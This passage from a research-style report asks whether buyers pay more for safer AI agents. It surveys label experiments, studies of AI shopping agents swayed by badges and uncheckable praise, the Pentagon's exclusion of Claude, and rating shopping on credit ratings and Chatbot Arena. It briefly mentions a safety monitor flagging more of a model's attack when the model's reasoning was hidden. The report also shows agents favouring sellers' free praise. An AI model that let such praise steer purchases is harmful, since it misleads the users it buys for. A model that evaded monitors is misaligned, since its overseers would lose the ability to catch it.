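Better functions mattered more than any label, making participants' odds of choosing a product about twelve times higher. For example, participants would have paid £48 more for a camera with better functions than for the basic £100 version. The two labels listing good features were worth about as much as better functions, except on televisions. The other labels, apart from grade G, were worth on average 40% as much as better functions, which would be about £19 on the camera.

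These amounts are uncertain even as estimates of what people would pay. Participants spent no money, although the researchers warned them that people tend to overstate what they would pay. For cameras, televisions and wearables, the estimated value of better functions was also larger than the biggest price difference participants saw. If a label was worth as much as those functions, the experiment did not directly test a price difference that large.

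A more worrying result for safety is that mediocre labels also made participants more likely to choose a device. A grade D more than doubled the odds, as did the label disclosing a short period of security support and the sharing of personal data. Participants never saw a grade A next to a grade D, so they may have preferred any label to none. A D might do worse in a shop that stocks several grades. But where few products have labels, as with AI agents now, a seller could profit from a certificate that reports only modest safety.

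Participants put the chance that someone could hack a device at 43% even when it had a grade A label, compared with 63% for grade G. Their estimate for a device with the seal of approval was similar to that for grade A, although the seal did not show how far the device exceeded the minimum standard.

### Choices that buyers believed were real

A study can reduce exaggeration by making people think their answers will cost them something. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues told participants they could receive a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Participants learned only afterwards that no such product existed and that everyone would receive $10 instead.

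In one set of choices, participants could take a $35 coupon for a device that would never get security updates or a smaller coupon for one that would get them automatically. Someone who preferred a $20 coupon for the device with updates was giving up $15 to get the updates. The researchers said they would carry out one choice at random, so participants had no reason to exaggerate.

The first part of the study, with 130 participants, estimated how much money people would give up for individual protections. In the study's statistical model, a participant who initially misunderstood both options would give up about $12 for automatic updates on the smoke detector, while one who understood both would give up about $16, or 27% of the price. This difference appeared even though the researchers had explained the terms to everyone before asking for a price. It gives some support to the idea in Zhang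 and colleagues' model that a certificate earns more when more buyers understand it.

Many respondents did not understand the terms at first. When asked what "no access control" meant, 60% answered incorrectly, often saying that the manufacturer had no control over the device. More than half misunderstood "identifiable" cloud storage, which means that stored data can reveal whose it is. Some thought it meant that only they could log in and see the data. Buyers might similarly misunderstand terms such as "sandboxed" or "human in the loop" on a certificate for AI agents.

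Participants did not value every protection. They would pay to have their identity removed from data stored in the cloud, but they preferred that option to no cloud storage, which protects privacy more. They also placed little or no value on replacing a password with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, mainly because it is less convenient. This is discouraging for agents that become safer by stopping more often to ask permission, since buyers may count the interruptions as a defect even when they understand why they happen.

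The dollar amounts are rough estimates. The margin of error on the value of automatic updates was about $5 either way. The researchers recruited people who were already interested in buying the devices, and these participants could not express a premium above $25. They were also giving up part of a discount, which may feel easier than spending their own money.

### How buyers treat a missing label

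In the second part of the study, 50 participants saw devices with either no security information or full labels showing five protections at their best or worst levels. They would pay significantly more for an unlabelled device than for one whose label showed poor practices. Their explanations suggest they assumed an unlabelled device was about as secure as others on the market.

Unravelling depends on buyers assuming the worst quality when a seller discloses nothing, but these buyers assumed average quality. A manufacturer with poor security would therefore do better to stay out of a voluntary scheme. The results for grade G in Johnson and colleagues' experiment support this, although the grade's disadvantage was clearly significant only for cameras. Emami-Naeini recommended a compulsory label for this reason, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

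A more informative label could help only if people use the information. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 500 people compared light bulbs, cameras and thermostats using four label designs. They first expected the more detailed labels to be more useful, but after making comparisons they moved towards designs that took less effort. Simple grades are easier to use but hide differences between risks. One solution is to print a simple label and publish the full results for those who want them, such as a company's security team.

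### From experiments to shops

Few studies have measured how secure devices sell in real shops. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, compared device sales with signals of security and privacy and found higher sales for devices with those signals. They think manufacturers may benefit from offering these protections at affordable prices and describing them where people buy the device, but they could not establish what caused the higher sales. Companies that publish details of their security may also have better-known brands or better products, which may explain the difference.

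None of these device studies separately measures how much buyers would pay to protect strangers. A security update protects the owner from spying and strangers from attacks through a hijacked camera, and participants priced the two together. The protections for stored personal data benefit mainly the owner and others in the household. Even a large premium for a secure device is therefore weak evidence that buyers would pay for an agent that avoids harming strangers.

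Singapore's government lets most manufacturers choose whether to get a cybersecurity label for their products, but requires one for Wi-Fi routers. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that they meet the lower two, while the upper two require tests by an approved laboratory. Requiring a label makes particular sense for routers, because attackers who control one can use it against other people's systems, and its owner may never notice.

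The United States has taken longer. President Biden's administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for consumer devices, in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the framework in March 2024. It paused the programme in June 2025 over the links to China of its lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, according to Neenan (2026). UL Solutions resigned that December, and the FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026.

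As of early December 2026, shoppers still can't buy a device with the Cyber Trust Mark, so nobody has measured the price premium it earns. The FCC commissioner in charge hopes labelled products will be on sale in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The security requirements, testing methods and public register of products are still unfinished. The FCC has suggested that the mark will give products a market advantage, but it has not offered manufacturers protection from lawsuits for taking part. A manufacturer must therefore weigh an unknown premium against the risk that customers will use its security claims against it in court.

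The FCC is also deciding how long a certificate should last. A committee of stakeholders recommended renewal every five years to spare manufacturers the burden, but the agency's public safety bureau prefers three because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The agency may require more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. It is taking comments on the proposals until 23 December. Even three years would be long for an AI agent, whose seller may replace the underlying model several times a year.

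### The measurements side by side

| Market | Premium or other effect | Design | Who benefits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay UK badge | About 7%, taken as extra sales | Real sales of identical listings with and without the badge | Buyer | Larger where badges are rare and the seller is new |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Customers responded to hygiene and restaurants improved | Real behaviour around the introduction of grades | Buyer | Every restaurant must display its grade |
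| Fair-trade coffee in shops | Almost 10% more sales | Store experiment with a placebo label | Growers | Buyers of the cheaper coffee resist price rises |
| Fair-trade coffee growers | Average gain close to zero | Records from a Central American association | Growers | More growers can join whenever the premium is attractive |
| Device labels in the UK | On average 40% of the value of better functions for most labels | Hypothetical choices | Mainly the buyer | Even a mediocre label beats none, but the lowest grade does not |
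| Device protections in the US | About $12 to $16 for automatic updates on a $60 device | Choices that participants believed were real | Mainly the buyer | Higher when the buyer understands the terms |
| Device sales and security signals | A boost in sales of unclear cause | Observed sales | Mainly the buyer | Affordable price and information at the point of sale |

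## How buyers of AI respond to safety information

The eBay and device studies measured what information about quality can be worth to a seller, but buyers of AI may not respond the same way. These buyers include people, companies and now AI agents that shop for others. Researchers have tested people and AI shoppers directly, but mostly with information about accuracy, privacy or general quality rather than safety.

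### A small market for AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recreated Akerlof's lemons problem with AI systems in place of used cars. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for every right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

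Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The line-up changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's score on an accuracy test, which the study calls partial disclosure. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which failed outside the test because their training data was poor. The test therefore had a false-pass rate of 33%. Under full disclosure, participants also saw a rating of the training data, which exposed all the bad systems. Only one group of 30 people, with nine bad systems, got this rating.

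These figures imply the following chances of a right answer for somebody who hands over a decision.

| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing any system with a high score | Choosing with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% (not tested) |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% (not tested) |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Without scores, it made sense to use AI only when three systems were bad, but scores made it sensible when six were bad as well.

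Partial disclosure changed which AI systems people chose, but didn't lead them to use AI more. With or without scores, participants handed over about 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were bad, 48% when six were bad and 33% when nine were. The scores cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 91%, 60% and 55% in those three markets, respectively. Participants who saw the scores got 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, three of the four high-scoring systems were among them, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

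Full disclosure increased use to about 58% of decisions and helped participants get three more answers right in every ten than those who saw only names. They still answered the other 42% of the questions themselves, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but didn't test them. The group was also small.

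This suggests that a seller with an imperfect certificate would mainly take customers from worse AI systems, and that many people would still prefer to do the work themselves even with perfect proof. The experiment can't show whether the good systems could have charged more, because every system cost the same to use.

The experiment also measures accuracy, not safety. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, but they still learned little. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Buyers of agents get far less feedback about rare accidents. A wrong answer in the experiment also harmed only the person who relied on it.

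### What people say they would pay

Trust may affect whether people pay for an AI service more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI service. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly linked to the amount, whether monthly or one-off. Median monthly amounts ranged from $2 for mental health support to $8.99 for help at work.

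These are correlations between survey answers. But if safety information works by raising trust, they suggest that a safer seller would find it easier to gain customers than to raise its price, much like the sellers with eBay badges.

Two studies found that people put a monetary value on privacy in AI services. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. They valued a promise that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month, which was more than they valued a promise that the company wouldn't train its models on those conversations. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak any data. Their average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and those who chose the personalised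 service bid more than that value. According to the paper, a guarantee of no leaks may be a stronger signal than many real labels can give. A certificate for an AI agent would be a weaker signal, because it can at best report that accidents are unlikely.

In both studies, the protection covered the buyer's own data. Neither these studies nor Erlei's experiment offered anyone a certified agent at a higher price than an uncertified one, so they don't measure how much more buyers would pay for a certified agent. Shahidi and colleagues think it is clear why people want AI agents, but not how much they will be willing to pay for them.

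### When an AI agent does the shopping

An agent that shops for its user could read every certificate and compare every test report, which few people would do. But it could also give too much weight to a safety badge.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models choose from a mock online shop that displayed eight versions of a product, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows. The researchers attached badges to products at random and varied their position, price, rating and number of reviews, so differences in the models' choices came from these features and not from product quality. The first three rows of the table show the chance that a model picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

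| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels out the badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that cancels out a move to the top row | about 110% | about 90% | 17% |

A premium of 65% to 138% would cover the cost of safety in every example so far, and it is much larger than the premium of about 7% that human buyers placed on the eBay badge. But the 65% to 138% range is an estimate from a statistical model of choices among eight different products. The researchers didn't test this directly by raising the price of a badged product to find the point at which the agents stopped choosing it.

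Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, did almost exactly that and found much lower values. They showed models two products with the same specifications, ratings and price, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o chose headphones "recommended by audio experts" more than half the time until they cost 19.8% more. The figure was 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.4% for GPT-4o mini, 4.0% for Claude Haiku and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Price probably mattered more here because the two products differed so little otherwise.

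Claude Sonnet's low figure reflects its strong sensitivity to price. When prices were equal, the experts' endorsement made all six models in the main comparison more likely to choose the endorsed option, but for Claude Sonnet a small price increase outweighed that effect. The value of a certificate could therefore depend on which model a customer's shopping agent runs on.

GPT-4o distinguished between relevant and irrelevant experts. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts. This is encouraging for certificates that state clearly what they cover. However, a claim that over 100,000 customers had bought the headphones was worth 21.4%, slightly more than the expert endorsement, even though popularity is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

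Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products. They tested ten short messages, including expert recommendations, claims of popularity and special offers. The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | A persuasive message | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first |
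|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 47 | 33 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 49 | 34 | −2 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 32 | −10 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 62 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 3 | −1 | 89 |
| People | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The most effective message was that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Ratings influenced most models' choices far more than people's, and GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever product was shown first, almost regardless of anything else.

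Instructions from the user could override these habits. When the researchers told a model that its user didn't trust experts, the messages had almost no effect. When they told it that the user highly valued expert recommendations, it nearly always chose the product with the message, largely ignoring price and rating. A single sentence of instruction could probably make a company's purchasing agent favour certified suppliers. But the agent might then accept any certificate at almost any price, so the company would also need to say which certificates count and how much they are worth.

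### Praise that costs nothing

Praise that any seller could write for free can sway AI shoppers. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools, such as a weather service, from public directories where each provider writes its own description. This market resembles one for AI agents more closely than a market for staplers does. Two models chose a tool about 43 percentage points more often when its description was loaded with uncheckable praise, such as "world-class". Adding a verifiable specification worked no better, and sometimes worse.

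Praise made one model more likely to choose a tool whose capacity was too small for the task (51% of the time, up from 16%), but it never moved choices towards a tool that covered the wrong subject. A warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models. If agents give free praise as much weight as verifiable facts, a safe seller has less reason to pay for proof of safety.

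Sellers can also tailor their descriptions to AI shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a few added more than 20 points.

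Sellers can't rely on such preferences, because a model update can change them. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the shop to favouring the top. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. The experiments also used ordinary consumer goods and harmless tools, and none included a safety certificate that the agent could check with the issuer.

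### Certificates as a condition for bidding

A company can pay certified sellers more, or it can consider only certified sellers. Requiring certification can make safety profitable even if the company pays no premium.

In the earlier worked example, the premium under the weak test was too small to cover the $15 cost of safety. Now suppose a customer accepts only certified sellers, and the contract is worth $50 to a seller before it pays for safety. With the same weak test, being safe raises a seller's chance of qualifying from 40% to 90%, which is worth $25 and more than covers the cost. This assumes that every qualified seller gets a contract and that, as before, a safe seller pays the $15 whether or not it passes.

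The advantage shrinks when qualified sellers compete on price, because risky sellers that wrongly passed the test can underbid the safe ones. Once competition pushes the value of the contract below $30, safety becomes unprofitable again. Sellers also have no reason to be safer than the certificate requires if the customer takes the lowest qualified bid. Evidence that companies demand certificates therefore shows that a certificate is worth having, but not that companies pay more for safer agents.

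Employers' rules could matter a lot for some products. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people with a paid plan for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, had bought it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. Employers or schools provided the rest, so a product like Copilot may benefit more from a certificate that purchasing departments trust than from one that users trust.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

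A large customer can also reject a seller because of its safety policies. Anthropic's terms for national security customers barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

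On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one on 25 September, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in its own or its contractors' continued use of Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

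The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier over usage limits is weak evidence about demand for reliable agents. Usage limits restrict what the customer may do with the product, whereas a certificate would measure safety that makes the product better for the customer, such as a low accident rate. The Pentagon could want an agent that rarely makes mistakes and still refuse to let its supplier decide what the agent is used for.

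The theory predicts that a self-interested buyer will pay nothing for safeguards that protect people outside the contract. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude as a reason not to buy at all. The exclusion also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so it affected other companies' choices. However, few customers have such power over their suppliers, and others may see the same limits as a reason to trust the seller.

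### Polls and purchases

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want safer AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to Beinsure's *86% of Americans back independent AI safety standards* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% want companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wants independent reviews before release. In a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run the safety tests.

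People's use of AI doesn't always match their stated opinions. Quinnipiac's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it was getting worse. In Zou's survey, 59% of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

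Trust also seems more closely related to use than to reputation. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that the newer companies have to earn trust through experience, although people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. If experience builds trust, people may be trusting an assistant's competence rather than its safety.

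People can sincerely support safety rules in polls and still not pay for safety when they buy. The pollsters asked about rules for every company and mentioned no price. In the earlier example of harm to outsiders, a selfish buyer would refuse to be the only one paying the $35 for safety, but could sensibly vote to make everybody pay it, because the rule would also protect that buyer from other people's agents. Support for mandatory standards is therefore poor evidence of demand for a voluntary certificate.

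Buyers also have little safety information to act on. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of what developers publish about prominent agents, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill. Zou's results on privacy suggest that this lack of information affects what buyers do. Nearly all users worried about their data, but whether they acted to protect it depended on whether they knew what the company did with it, not on how worried they were.

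## How sellers shop for a favourable rating

Sellers can use honest ratings to mislead even buyers who look for safety information. A seller asks several raters for a rating, or one rater several times, and publishes only the best result. This practice, known as rating shopping, works because every rating contains some error. The highest of several ratings is usually highest partly because of luck, and buyers who don't know about the others mistake that luck for quality.

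### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose an agent deserves a safety score of 70 out of 100. Raters are right on average, but they make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of their scores fall between 65 and 75. The highest score tends to rise with every extra rating, even though no rater favours the seller.

| Ratings taken | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Average published score |
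|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 |

The middle column is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

overstatement = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the n ratings can be the highest, and the other n − 1 must then fall below it. The first few extra ratings raise the expected highest rating the most. The second rating adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the tenth adds only about 0.05.

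Shopping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival's agent deserves 75. If both sellers get one rating, the worse agent scores higher 24% of the time. If the worse agent's seller instead gets five ratings and publishes the highest, that figure rises to 55%.

Buyers who know that a seller took five ratings can correct the reported score by subtracting 5.8 points. The corrected score is more accurate than a single rating, with a typical error of 3.3 points instead of 5. Shopping therefore misleads buyers only if they don't know how many ratings each seller took. If they assume that everyone takes five, they also subtract 5.8 points from a seller that took only one, even though its score wasn't inflated. To keep up, that seller has to start shopping too and pay for the extra tests.

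The overstatement is smaller if raters tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them. If every rater overlooks the same danger, the seller gains little by shopping, but buyers still see a rating that is too high.

### Taking a test again

Repeated attempts also weaken a pass-fail certificate. The strict test in the earlier worked example passed 90% of safe sellers and 10% of risky ones. Suppose half the sellers are safe, and sellers can retake the test for free until they pass or reach a limit that buyers know. Errors are independent across attempts.

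| Attempts allowed | Risky sellers that pass | Reward for being safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $19.20 |
| 2 | 19% | $19.84 |
| 3 | 27% | $17.15 |
| 4 | 34% | $14.64 |
| 5 | 41% | $12.57 |

A second attempt helps slightly, because nearly all the safe sellers that failed the first through bad luck pass the second. By the fourth attempt, the reward no longer covers the $15 cost of being safe. Buyers who wrongly believe that sellers get only one attempt think 90% of labelled sellers are safe, but after four attempts only 74% are.

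### Complex products and trusting buyers

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained in 2009 why sellers have more reason to shop for ratings when a product is complex. In their model, rating agencies report their honest estimates, and the seller sees the ratings before deciding which to disclose. Agencies largely agree about a simple product, so a second rating is rarely worth buying. They disagree more about a complex one, which gives the seller a better chance of finding a favourable rating.

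Buying a second rating is profitable only if ratings of the same agent vary enough. Suppose each published point brings in $2,000 and a rating costs $3,000. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, buying two and publishing the better one brings in an extra $1,130 on average, which is less than the second rating costs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the extra income averages $5,640, which is more than the second rating costs.

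Safety ratings for AI agents are likely to be among the more complex ratings. Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, flagged far more of the Mythos 5 attack when it wasn't shown the model's written reasoning. Two honest testers who made different choices, such as what to show a monitor, could reach very different verdicts.

Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on buyers who don't account for the selection. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) studies a market with both these trusting buyers and sophisticated buyers who understand the seller's incentives. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency judges it correctly with a known probability. The seller sees each report and pays only for those it wants to publish. Trusting buyers believe whatever rating they see, and if they see none, they assume the investment is average.

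Suppose each agency is right 80% of the time and reports honestly. With one agency, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating. With two, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one. The agencies disagree about 32% of investments. In those cases the two reports cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the investment is good. But the seller publishes only the good report, so trusting buyers believe the chance is 80%. The seller may then set a price that only trusting buyers will pay, and sophisticated buyers turn down an investment they would have bought at a fair price.

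Bolton and colleagues conclude that two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one honest agency, even though two reports contain more information. The result holds only if there are enough trusting buyers for a seller to profit from selling to them alone. If all buyers were sophisticated, sellers would not shop for ratings. Two honest agencies still produce a better outcome than a single agency that knowingly inflates its ratings.

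Competition between rating agencies is harmful here because it lets the seller hide the second report. If sellers had to buy and publish both ratings, buyers would get all the available information, which would be better than letting sellers choose between the agencies.

The trusting buyers in this model resemble the participants in the smart-device experiment, who assumed average security when a label was missing. A large company's security team may behave more like the sophisticated buyers and ask a seller which other tests it took.

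### Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for it. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

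Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment-grade") ratings when Fitch's market share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

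Becker and Milbourn reject rating shopping as the explanation for this. Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company can add a Fitch rating, but it can't hide the other two. Companies did tend to add one when their existing ratings were low, which looks like shopping, but this would not make the ratings from Moody's and S&P rise. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its incentive to be accurate.

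Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute even the effect of competition. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also controlled for lasting differences between industries, so the result appears to depend on the method.

Evidence from other kinds of ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the only existing agency.

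Shopping for ratings is easier with structured products, which bundle many loans into new securities. Public information isn't enough to rate them, so an issuer can prevent a rating by withholding its data. Bolton and colleagues report that in 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. His account is direct testimony that shopping happened, but it doesn't measure how much shopping inflated the ratings.

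Anyone who can buy an AI agent can test it and publish the result, much as Moody's can rate a bond without being paid. But a tester needs the developer's cooperation to see internal records or test an unreleased model.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have been able to shop for scores on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. Its users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each opponent. The scores measure which answers people prefer, not how safe a model is, but developers would have the same opportunity to shop for a safety score.

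Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

To test the effect of selection, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and selection needs only chance differences to raise a score. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score roughly 20 points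 too high on average.

In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of this difference may be real. If versions vary as much in true quality as in luck, half of the winner's average lead reflects better quality, and customers benefit from that half if the company releases the winner.

The paper also simulates the effect, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary mentions a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The live trials are therefore more useful, although they involved only two pairs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

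Meta's customers could not count on getting the version of Llama 4 Maverick that leaderboard voters had liked. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operator said that Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly released version separately.

Selection has a smaller effect on leaderboards that give every model the same questions, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* how large a lead must be to count as statistical evidence after hidden selection. Trying 27 related versions raises that threshold as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would, depending on how alike the versions are.

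That likeness is hard to measure even with full access to the models. For one family of models, Yang and Chen estimated a correlation of 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of chance, but 0.92 when they treated one test's subject areas as the source. By the formula above, the score of the best of 27 versions would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations under the first estimate and 0.6 under the second. An outsider can't calculate the correlation because they never see the losing versions.

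Chance may be a bigger problem than selection on such leaderboards. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one provider's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if no provider had chosen among versions of its model.

### The operator's reply and the current rules

The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, rejected the criticism. According to The Decoder, it defended testing before release as a way for developers to learn what people prefer. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that it had had rules for such tests since March 2024 and promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions. It also argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in.

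Votes cast after a model's release reduce the overstatement in its score. If the score rests on 2,000 votes from before release and 8,000 from after, only a fifth of the original overstatement remains. But the score is most inflated at launch, when the developer has the most reason to advertise it.

Arena has since tightened its rules on what developers release, which addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. Under its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, or if the developer doesn't release it within two weeks of the score. It labels the score as preliminary until the official release.

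Arena's rules don't stop a developer from choosing the best of many versions. Developers can still test as many as they need, and Arena adds only the released one to the public ranking. The rules are stricter for models already on the market. Once a test of one of these models begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever the result, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

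### Testing the remedies

The table compares ways to limit shopping when a seller could obtain five independent ratings of the same agent. Both columns are in standard deviations of a single rating's error.

| What buyers see | Average overstatement | Random error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five, number hidden | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Best of three under a cap, number hidden | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Best of five, number known and allowed for | 0 | 0.67 |
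| Average of all five | 0 | 0.45 |
| One rating from an assigned rater | 0 | 1.00 |

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Cutting the number from 27 to 3 would reduce the overstatement from about 2.0 to 0.85 standard deviations, so over 40% of it would remain. A developer could also test three more versions the following month. They therefore also want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently.

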